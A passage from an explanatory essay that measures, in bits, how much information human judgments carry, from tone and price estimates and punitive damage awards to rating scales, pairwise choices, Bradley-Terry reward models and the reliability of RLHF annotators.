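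A learner can make some use of this dependence. The previous estimate alone accounted for 6.1% of the variance. A learner that subtracts its effect is left with 93.9% of the variance before it considers the current tone and 17.4% afterwards, so the estimate carries

½ log₂(0.939 / 0.174) = 1.22 bits.

Knowing the previous tone as well would raise this to 1.27 bits. A learner that treats the answers as independent gets 1.04 bits, so it loses up to a fifth of the available information. Correcting for the dependence also seems safe. In *Sequential dependencies in magnitude scaling of loudness*, removing it reduced the variability of the judgments and left the slope of the loudness curve unchanged.

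The greater danger is that a learner will be overconfident. DeCarlo and Cross point out that a similar pattern appears if attention or strategy drifts, so that successive errors resemble each other. Either way, the errors cancel less than independent ones would. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.38 (the average weight that Jesteadt and colleagues found for the previous log estimate), the average of 100 successive judgments is only about as reliable as the average of 45 independent ones, and a learner that assumes independence would overstate its evidence by a factor of more than two.

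In another experiment, Jesteadt and colleagues eliminated the effect of the previous trial by playing five random tones between trials. They still preferred to correct for the effect statistically, because playing the tones was slow and hard on the observers.

### Guessing what things cost

People might rely on the previous tone only because tones are hard to remember. *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009) tested this with familiar objects. In the first experiment, 25 people saw photographs of 100 Ikea chairs, priced from £6.49 to £489, and typed what they thought each one cost.

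On average, the true price explained 49% of the variance in a person's log estimates, which comes to about 0.49 bits per chair. People overestimated the prices of cheap chairs and underestimated those of expensive ones, but this distortion does not in itself reduce the information in their estimates.

The estimates also moved towards the previous answer and, more weakly, away from the previous chair's true price. For chairs of the same price, an estimate was about 12% higher when the previous one was twice as high. Together the two shifts explained 3.7% of the variance, and correcting for them would raise the information only from 0.49 to 0.51 bits. As with the tones, the trial two back had no reliable effect.

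Matthews and Stewart then showed 110 pairs of women's shoes to two further groups of 28, and told only one group the true price after each answer. Without feedback, each estimate again moved towards the previous one. With feedback, this effect almost disappeared, and estimates moved slightly towards the true price just shown. This suggests that people were using the previous item as a reference point, since a habit of repeating similar answers should have continued despite the feedback. Feedback also raised the information from 0.39 to 0.49 bits, but annotators asked about their own values get no such feedback.

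### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

Prices have a correct answer, but punitive damages do not. These are sums that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how people set them. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe the same experiment, which the oil company Exxon funded:

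1. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and wrote 28 versions of cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Each person read ten.
2. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely to punish it, also from 0 to 6. A third named a sum in dollars.
3. For each case, the researchers drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict of a simulated jury. They repeated this many times and calculated how well the verdicts of one set of juries correlated with those of another.

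The correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and only 0.42 for dollars.

We can convert these figures to bits if we assume that each verdict is the public's shared view of the case plus an error, that different juries' errors are independent and equally large, and that both the views and the errors are roughly normally distributed. The correlation between two juries' verdicts then equals r², where r is the correlation between one jury's verdict and the shared view. A verdict carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.89) = 1.59 bits about that view when the jury rates punishment, but only 0.39 bits when it sets a dollar amount.

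The same method works for one person's answer. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports the share of variance in individual answers due to differences between the cases. That share takes the place of r².

| Response | Agreement between juries | Bits per jury of 12 | Variance due to the case, one person | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 1.47 | 29% | 0.25 |
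| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 49% | 0.49 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.39 | 6% | 0.04 |
| Logarithm of dollars | not reported | – | 42% | 0.39 |

The last two rows describe the same answers. Taking logarithms cannot add information, so the dollar figures must already contain the 0.39 bits found on the log scale. A learner that uses the raw dollar figures gets only 0.04 bits, because a few enormous awards outweigh all the others. On a log scale, one person's award carries more information about the case than a rating of outrage and only a little less than a rating of punishment. Part of the advantage over outrage may come from company size, which varied between cases and affected awards but not ratings.

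If a share s of the variance in single answers is due to the case, the standard formula predicts that two averages of n answers each will correlate at ns/(1 + (n − 1)s). This gives 0.43 for raw dollars, very close to the figure for the simulated juries, and 0.90 for log dollars, about the same as for punishment. The unbounded scale therefore did much less damage to the information than to the awards themselves. Sunstein and colleagues accept that log awards are fairly predictable but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars.

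They attribute the scatter to the missing modulus. Two jurors may agree that one case is two and a half times as bad as another, yet one juror awards $200,000 and $500,000 while the other awards $10 million and $25 million. Converting each person's awards to ranks removes these differences in unit and raises the share of variance due to the case to 51%, which corresponds to 0.51 bits. Ranking requires several answers from the same person, however.

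Another remedy was to ask for a punishment rating instead of a dollar award, then convert the rating to dollars with a fitted formula. In 25 of the 28 cases, the converted awards were closer to the median award of everyone asked than the simulated juries' own dollar awards were. Asking for dollars directly more than doubled the error in the typical case.

These figures measure what an answer conveys about the public's shared view, and they count all disagreement as noise. Some of it was surely real disagreement, so an answer may convey more about the juror who gave it. Average punishment ratings from different demographic groups correlated at about 0.99, but averaging hides differences between individuals, and the case explained only half the variance in single ratings. For more varied public issues, from endangered falcons to public health, Kahneman and colleagues report that the issue explained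 16% of the variance in ratings of importance and 4% in the amount people said they would pay, or 0.13 and 0.03 bits.

The number can also depend on what other cases the person considers. In another experiment with 114 people, those who saw only a case of business fraud gave a median award of $5 million, and those who saw only a case of an injured child gave $2 million. Among people who judged both, 75% gave more for the child, and the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. Kahneman and colleagues take this as evidence that the comparison changed how people felt about the cases, as well as the numbers they used.

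### Asking how much better one answer is

An annotator comparing two chatbot answers could say that one is "three times as good" as the other. A literal ratio requires a zero point for quality, which nobody has defined, and some answers are worse than no answer. But the number can still indicate how large the difference is.

Suppose that the true differences in quality between pairs of answers follow a normal distribution around zero, and that annotators' reported differences correlate with them at r² = 0.5, close to the figures for chair prices and punishment ratings. The annotators then pick the better answer 75% of the time. Their choice alone carries 0.28 bits about the true difference, and the reported difference carries 0.50. The 0.28 is higher than the 0.19 bits calculated earlier for a yes-or-no answer that is right 75% of the time, because annotators seldom pick the wrong answer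 when the gap is large, so their choice also carries some information about the gap's size. Asking "how much better?" would nearly double the information, but add less than a quarter of a bit.

Even that gain depends on knowing the annotator's unit. When a new annotator says "three times as good", the learner finds out little more than which answer they prefer, because it can't tell whether they say "three times" often or almost never. It makes sense to collect many judgments from each person and compare each number with that person's others, on a log scale or by rank. Shuffling the items and recording their order would let a learner correct for the influence of the previous answer. A slider with fixed ends gives everyone the same range, though people may still use it differently.

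Developers could also supply a modulus, such as a sample pair with a stated difference. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less after people saw average or example awards. But some of that agreement may just reflect the examples. If annotators move towards a number the developer chose, their answers will look more consistent without conveying any more about what they value.

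## Ratings of value on fixed scales

Films and chatbot replies have no correct scores, so their ratings cannot be sorted into the table used for tones, which has a row for each true level.

### Rating the same thing twice

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, avoided this problem while studying recommender systems, which suggest films or products from users' past ratings. They define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one placed some value on a thing. They have people rate the same items twice and measure how much the first rating reveals about the second.

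Let V be a person's preference for an item, and R₁ and R₂ the two ratings. If the preference is the only thing that connects the ratings, they form a chain R₁ ← V → R₂, and the data processing inequality gives

I(R₁;R₂) ≤ I(V;R₁).

Nobody can observe the right-hand side, which is the value information in one rating, but the left-hand side can be calculated from just a table of first ratings against second ratings.

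The bound can be quite loose because noise affects both answers. In the first section's example, a person answers a yes/no question about side effects correctly 90% of the time. Two independent answers to that question agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits, although each carries 0.53 bits about the person's wish.

A researcher can get a better estimate by assuming more about the noise. If preferences and errors are roughly normal and both ratings are equally noisy, the formula used for the simulated juries applies. When the two ratings have a correlation of ρ, one rating carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ) bits about the underlying preference, while the two ratings share only −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. At a correlation of 0.8, one rating carries 1.16 bits and the two ratings share 0.74.

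### When the bound fails

Kluver and colleagues point out two big assumptions. The two ratings must be independent given the user's preference, and that preference must be the same for both.

The first assumption fails if people remember their earlier answers. Suppose that in half of all cases the person answering about side effects remembers their first answer and repeats it. The two answers then agree 91% of the time and share 0.56 bits, more than the 0.53 that either carries, so the figure is no longer a lower bound. Anything else that pushes both ratings the same way has a similar effect. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators rated the same translations twice, two months apart, and those who started from errors suggested by an AI system agreed best with their own earlier scores. The paper presents this as an advantage, but if the same suggestions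 appeared both times, some of the agreement comes from them.

Personal rating habits can also make the two ratings share information. If one person gives every film a four and another gives every film a two, the two ratings share one bit when both people's data are pooled, even though neither person has revealed anything about any film.

A change of taste between the two answers breaks the second assumption and lowers the estimate. If 10% of people change their minds about side effects, the shared information falls from 0.32 to 0.20 bits. This is still a lower bound on what the first answer conveyed about the person's wish at the time, but a weaker one. The estimate may therefore be too high if the gap between ratings is short, and too low if it is long.

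### Film ratings in bits

Kluver and colleagues applied the bound to film ratings from an earlier experiment by Cosley and others:

| Scale | Shared information (bits per rating) | Most the scale could carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.423 | 1 |
| 6 points | 0.825 | 2.58 |
| 10 points | 0.813 | 3.32 |

They ran no new experiment. They thought the question needed a study that would split users between rating scales, have them rate many films, and have them rate the same films again later. They reported that no one had yet done such a study.

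The six-point scale yields almost twice as much information as the two-point scale, and the ten-point scale yields no more than the six-point one. The 0.012-bit gap between the six-point and ten-point scales is too small to mean much. The sampling bias described in the section on tones also raises the estimates more for longer scales. With 1,000 re-rated films, it could add up to 0.06 bits to the ten-point figure and almost nothing to the two-point one.

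Correcting for the noise in both ratings raises the estimates. If thumbs up and thumbs down were equally common and equally error-prone, 0.423 shared bits would imply about 0.62 bits of value information per rating. Under the normal approximation, 0.825 shared bits would imply about 1.26. So a film rating on a good scale probably carries around one bit, less than half of what people convey when identifying a tone.

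### Why extra points stop helping

A person who rates the same film on two evenings often gives slightly different scores. Once neighbouring points on the scale differ by less than this variation, the choice between them is mostly chance, and dividing the scale more finely makes the responses more varied without adding value information.

The size of the effect follows from the normal model. Suppose a judgment has some reliability, meaning the correlation between two judgments of the same item before the person rounds them to a point on the scale. If the boundaries between points are well placed, the rating then carries at least this many bits:

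| Points on the scale | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| No rounding | 0.50 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

At a reliability of 0.8, lengthening the scale from two points to five almost doubles the information a rating carries, and going from ten points to an unlimited number adds 0.06 bits. Careful judges gain more from a long scale than erratic ones do.

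In simulations of rating scales with up to about 70 points, Kluver and colleagues also found that information rose with the number of points and then levelled off. The maximum was lower when ratings were noisier and higher when the simulated preferences had more distinct levels.

They also measured a recommender's predictions, using the Jester dataset. The predictions shared at most about 0.25 bits of information with users' ratings. The scale used to collect the system's input ratings limited this amount, and a ten-point scale did best. Another drawback of long scales is that people take more time over each rating, which the section on information per minute discusses.

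### Decades of advice on scale length

Survey researchers have argued since the 1920s about how many points a rating scale should have, mostly in terms of reliability rather than bits. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reviews the dispute. Symonds recommended seven points in 1924, and Miller's review of the tone experiments later strengthened the case for seven. Garner thought people conveyed the most information with more than 20 categories, but Green and Rao saw little gain beyond six or seven. Matell and Jacoby concluded in 1971 that even two might be enough.

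Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 for two points, 0.86 for three, 0.91 for five, 0.93 for seven, 0.94 for eight and nine, and 0.90 for 101. The correlation for 101 points was statistically significantly lower than for eight and nine, but people also wrote their answers on that scale instead of circling a number. Each person used all eleven scales in one sitting, so answering on one scale may have made their answers on another more stable.

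Such correlations understate how much less information short scales carry. Two-point answers that correlate at 0.88, with both options equally common, share 0.67 bits, while roughly normal nine-point ratings that correlate at 0.94 share about 1.55 bits. Reliability measures the share of the variation in a response that is repeatable, and a two-point response has little variation. This may explain why some of the older studies found that the number of points hardly mattered.

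Simulations in *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) point to a similar optimum. Agreement between raters rose steadily up to seven scale points and then barely changed, even with 100. A review quoted in RMT's *Notes and Quotes* advises against scales with only two or three options and reports minimal returns beyond nine.

Ganzfried (2016) concludes in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* that fewer points can be better even without noise. In one example, half the items have a true score of 30 out of 100 and half have 60, for an average of 45. With two options, the 30s become 0 and the 60s become 1, which rescales to an average of 50. With three options, they become 0 and 1 out of 2, which rescales to 25. In random simulations, two options gave a more accurate average than three 37% of the time. In the example, however, both scales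 separate the 30s from the 60s and carry exactly one bit per rating. The error comes from the rescaling, and a learner that knew what each option stood for would not make it.

The range of numbers matters even less when people can use fractions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and could use fractions on all three scales. The items ranged from pairs of sentences, scored for similarity, to chatbot answers. The reliability of the students' average score was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.953 on the 0 to 100 scale.

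These high figures describe a whole panel. The standard formula for averages gives a single student's ratings reliabilities of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, or about 0.76, 0.61 and 0.71 bits about the panel's shared view. On the 0 to 5 scale, one student's score carried about 1.1 bits for the similarity of two sentences, but only 0.4 bits for answers to open-ended questions. Rating answers is closer to what RLHF annotators do, though the 0.4-bit figure treats the students' real differences in taste as noise.

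### People who rate AI outputs again

Few AI projects ask annotators to repeat a judgment, and some of those ask for only a few repeats. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), for example, checks its annotators' self-agreement on five questions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the better tests, because the participants judged answers to their own past questions. They compared two replies from an AI model, one drawing on stored information about them, and chose from five options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

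If both sides were equally popular, 68% agreement would mean about 0.10 shared bits, which implies that each judgment carries 0.28 bits of value information about which reply the person prefers. The sample is small, so the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. A switch to "about the same" also counts as disagreement. Even so, "slightly better" ratings seem to have carried very little information, and the researchers tested their reward model only on the clear preferences.

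Professional translators appear far steadier. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), translators marked errors in machine translations from English to Japanese and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with some translations appearing twice. Their scores differed by 5.9 points on average from their own earlier scores and by 15.9 from other translators' scores. But the repeats came from the same document, and the translators could return to earlier screens, so they may have remembered or looked up their first scores. Another group in the study scored one translation at a time, and their repeat scores differed by 9.7 points.

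Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator scored the same friendly response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The dataset had 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of them. The paper also reports an average gap of 23.7 points over all the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with that fraction because the pairs in that fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

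Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which an annotator had rated identical exchanges inconsistently. They judged that in 57% the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the annotator had apparently formed a view on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. For example, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers had picked the 44 cases for gaps of at least 15 points, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such lapses are.

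The retest method counts only the information that stays the same between occasions. Random answers to a greeting share no information, so the estimate is correctly close to zero. The annotator's changing view of the role-model answer may reflect things they care about, but the method doesn't count those changes.

### Ratings against comparisons in translation

Many researchers assume that people judge more reliably when they compare two items than when they score one. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better of two or stated no preference. Both groups saw some items twice.

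The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Data included | 5-point ratings (alpha) | Pairwise judgments (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Each rater's scores standardised | 0.282 | not applicable |
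| Only self-consistent raters | 0.506 (8 of 16 raters, standardised) | 0.391 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Only the less disputed items | 0.324 (standardised) | 0.352 |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), which shares two authors with the original study, cites the figures 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that the usual assumption is false for translation. It attributes the pairwise figure to removing disputed items, but in the original results that figure comes from removing raters.

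Most of that gap depends on the filtering. With everyone included, the two methods were equally reliable. Dropping raters who contradicted themselves improved the reliability of ratings more than that of comparisons, partly because more people had been inconsistent in the rating task. The cut-offs also differed between the tasks, and only five people remained in the pairwise group. Dropping disputed items instead made comparisons slightly more reliable than ratings, since two similarly flawed translations are hard to choose between. Raters also agreed with themselves somewhat better on comparisons (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, ratings seem to have been about as reliable as comparisons, and slightly more reliable once the researchers had standardised them.

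The ratings were more useful than the comparisons for training. A reward model trained on the ratings ranked new translations more accurately, with a correlation of 0.22 with a standard automatic measure, compared with 0.13 for a model trained on the comparisons. It also led to greater improvement when used to train a translation system. Using only the self-consistent raters made little difference to either reward model, perhaps because it also left less data.

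Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change whose values the data represent. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining annotators may agree more, but they are no longer a fair sample of the people consulted.

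### Raters who use the scale differently

One annotator's four may be another's two. A simple model writes the score that rater j gives to item i as

Rᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼVᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where aⱼ is the rater's generosity, bⱼ is how widely they spread their scores, and ε is noise. Standardising subtracts each rater's own average and divides by their own standard deviation, which removes differences in a and b.

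How much information this recovers depends on how much raters differ. Suppose that preferences, noise and generosity all have the same variance, and that all raters spread their scores equally widely. Pooling the raw scores then yields 0.29 bits per rating, correcting for each rater's exact generosity yields 0.50, and correcting for generosity estimated from only ten ratings per person yields about 0.43. If alpha is treated as the share of variance that raters have in common, standardising the scores in the translation study raised the information about the shared view from about 0.19 to 0.24 bits per rating, a gain of a quarter without any extra judgments.

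Groups of raters can also differ. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) gave two groups the same English-to-German translations and the same instructions. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage and gave an average score of 81.8, while the other marked 1.00 errors per passage but gave a higher average score of 84.5.

Clear descriptions of each level may help prevent such differences. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the open 0 to 100 scale with steps of five points, described what each range meant and added a tutorial, disagreement between translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Translators disagreed with their own ratings about as much as before. As with the sample awards shown to jurors, some of the improvement may have come from people adopting the designers' standards.

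Standardising can also erase real information. An annotator whose average is low may be strict, may have received worse answers, or may dislike most of what the system writes. Subtracting the average treats all three cases as strictness. Assigning items at random deals with differences in answer quality but can't separate strictness from real dislike.

A single correction per rater also fails if the rater's scoring drifts. Someone who discovers a new kind of error halfway through a session may mark it from then on, and Zouhar and colleagues note that common annotation tools don't let people revise earlier scores. A retest can miss this kind of change. If a person gives every item one point less in the second session, the two sets of scores share as much information as they would without the shift, because each first score predicts the second equally well. But a learner that mixes the sessions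 without correcting for the shift will treat it as a difference between items. Repeating a few fixed items throughout the work would expose the drift, as long as the annotator doesn't recognise them.

Thumbs-up ratings can rank answers more finely when some raters are harder to please than others, because the share of thumbs up can then vary from answer to answer. If everyone gave a thumbs up to exactly the same answers, even a thousand raters would sort them into only two groups. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that when the raters' thresholds aren't known in advance, the number of raters needed for a near-perfect ranking grows at least with the square of the number of items. Ranking twice as many answers therefore takes about four times as many raters, or more.

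## Choosing the better of two

A strict annotator and a generous one may give the same answer different scores and still agree on which of two answers is better. A pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses the better of two items, needs no scale, so differences in how people use scales can't distort it. Reward models typically learn from these choices, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

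### The Bradley-Terry model

A learner needs a rule that connects noisy choices to what the person values. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score r, and the log odds that a person prefers item A to item B equal the difference between the two scores:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = r_A − r_B, or P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The last column of the table assumes that the learner knows the size of the gap but not which item is better.

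| Gap between scores | How often the person picks the better item | Information in one choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |

However large the gap, one choice carries at most one bit, because it has only two possible outcomes.

Only differences between scores matter in the model. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so choices alone can't show whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. The unit of the scores also depends on the noise in a person's choices, so if the person becomes more consistent and their values stay the same, all the gaps between scores grow.

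Choices can also hide how much two options differ in value. In an example from Casper and colleagues, the judge always values action A at 1. Action B is worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The judge therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, even though the judge's average estimate of B's value is 4.

### From agreement to bits

Researchers seldom know which answer is better, but they often report how often two annotators agree. Suppose two equally noisy annotators agree 73% of the time, their errors are independent, and each side wins half the comparisons. The number of bits each choice carries about their shared view then depends on how the errors are distributed.

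The test-retest bound from the previous section also works with two people, and it gives a minimum. Once the learner knows one person's choice, it can predict the other's with 73% accuracy, so the two choices share

1 − H(0.73) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits.

If errors are spread evenly, each annotator picks the better item with the same probability p on every pair. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

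p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p = ½(1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) = 0.84.

Each choice then carries 1 − H(0.84) = 0.36 bits.

Alternatively, a share c of the pairs may be so clear that nobody errs, while people flip a coin on the rest. The annotators agree on all the clear pairs and on half of the others:

c + ½(1 − c) = 0.73, so c = 0.46.

If a learner can tell which choices are coin flips, it gets one bit from each clear pair and nothing from the rest, or 0.46 bits on average. Otherwise, it can predict a second person's choice from the first only 73% of the time, so the first choice carries 0.16 bits of information about the second.

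With independent errors, any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a figure between 0.36 and 0.46. For example, the figure is 0.40 if both the gaps and the noise are normally distributed.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training a model to write summaries, reports that single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority verdict of three labellers agreed on 77%. Majority voting can't improve on coin flips, so if the coin-flip account were right, agreement would have stayed at 72%. If errors were evenly spread, it would have risen to about 78%. The observed 77% is much closer to 78%, which favours the lower end of the range, at least for summaries.

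The same arithmetic limits a reward model's measured accuracy. At 73% agreement, a model that predicted the shared view perfectly would match a single annotator's choices only 73% to 84% of the time.

### Published agreement rates

The table applies the three calculations to rates that researchers have published for language models.

| Who agreed, and on what | Agreement | Minimum (bits) | Errors spread evenly (bits) | Clear pairs and coin flips (bits) |
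|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, on which argument is more persuasive (2026) | 56% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic's annotators, on chatbot answers (2022) | 63% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same people three days later, on answers to their own questions (2026) | 68% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's labellers, on following instructions (2022) | 72.6% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's labellers, on summaries (2020) | 73% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
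| Labellers and researchers, on summaries (2020) | 77% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The persuasiveness figure comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used human judges to check an AI judge, not to train a model. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the 63% to Anthropic. The newest rate, 68%, comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and Kaufmann and colleagues report the 72.6%.

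Most of these choices therefore seem to carry between a fifth and a half of a bit about a shared view. The rates are not strictly comparable. Kaufmann and colleagues note that OpenAI screened its labellers partly for agreement with the researchers' own choices. For the summaries, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Both practices raise agreement partly by favouring the researchers' standards.

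The agreement rate also depends on how ties are treated. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* leaves out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), expert and outside annotators judged 209 pairs of answers and could call a pair equal. With ties set aside, the two groups gave the same verdict 77% of the time and opposite verdicts 6.5% of the time. The remaining 16.5% are presumably pairs that one group called equal. If so, the groups agreed on 92% of the pairs where both took a side. Forcing people to choose on close pairs would have produced a much lower rate from the same opinions.

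Difficulty also changes the figures within a single project. Agreement on summaries ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers and the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. If errors were evenly spread, each judgment would carry 0.23 bits at 65% agreement and 0.59 bits at 85%.

Whether people choose more consistently than they rate depends on the material. The translation study in the previous section found little difference before filtering. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that choices were more consistent. The rank correlation between one annotator and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

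### Three reasons to disagree

Two people may choose differently because one of them is inconsistent, because the items are nearly equal in value, or because they want different things. An agreement rate does not distinguish these causes, although they have different consequences for a learner.

Asking the same person again reveals inconsistency, and averaging repeated choices reduces it. People also reverse their choices, but mostly when the two options are close in value, so choosing the worse one makes little difference. When people value different things, each may be perfectly consistent. Their disagreement is then information about their values, which a learner loses if it treats the differences as noise around one shared set of values.

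*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets of AI answers. Many arose because people differed over how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, or whether and how a model should refuse a request. Some were matters of personal taste. Averaging more votes would identify the length most people prefer, but not which users want short answers.

A person can also be consistent while judging something the researcher didn't intend. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answers on a retest. Interviews or comparisons across many questions could reveal the difference, and better instructions might remove it.

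A single set of Bradley-Terry scores can't represent such differences. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises an earlier project for pooling many people's choices between patients into one set of scores when the individual choices had varied greatly. If half the public strongly favoured one patient and half strongly favoured the other, the two patients would get the same tied scores as if everyone were indifferent. Giving each annotator a separate reward function avoids this, but each function then has to be learned from far fewer choices. Casper and colleagues also cite a proof that a learner can't recover a mixture of reward functions from pairwise choices without further context.

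### Asking the same moral question twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people choose between two patients who need the same kidney. Their larger study worked as follows:

1. They recruited 82 people for ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients, who differed in features such as years of life gained, elderly dependents and time on the waiting list.
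2. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Three had an obvious answer and three were controversial. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeat.
3. They excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, such as giving the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life. They analysed the 52 people who had answered at least 300 questions.

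The results let us separate differences between people from each person's inconsistency. The value information about an individual is the entropy of everyone's choices minus the entropy that remains once the learner knows that individual's usual choice. For the most evenly divided pair, this is about 1.00 − 0.57 = 0.42 bits.

| Pair of patients | Choices for the more popular patient | How often people made their own usual choice | Value information about the person (bits) |
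|---|---|---|---|
| Three obvious pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% | 0.07 at most |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% | about 0.36 |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% | about 0.42 |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% | about 0.32 |

Two participants picked at random would agree on the second controversial pair only half the time, so converting their agreement into bits would give zero. Yet each choice carries a lot of information about the person who made it. Choices on the obvious pairs, where participants almost always agree, carry almost no information because a learner could have guessed them.

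The last column is approximate. Calculating it from the average makes the values too low, because some people were much steadier than others. But the stability figures are somewhat inflated, because even someone flipping a coin twenty times would make their "usual choice" about 59% of the time.

Close calls account for part of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how far apart that person ranked the two patients. For the controversial pairs, participants chose more consistently when the gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Carelessness seems a less likely cause, because participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

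The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions. Even models trained on a perfectly consistent artificial judge agreed only 89% of the time from one session to another, so much of the apparent change in people's values comes from having few choices per session.

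People make similar reversals on other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds between sessions about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

### Differences that judges don't notice

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split in people's choices means that two items are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers another explanation, that one item is much better but people fail to notice. For example, a chatbot's answer may be fluent but contain a subtle error that takes half an hour to find.

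Xing adds two terms to the model:

log odds of preferring A = η + βΔ.

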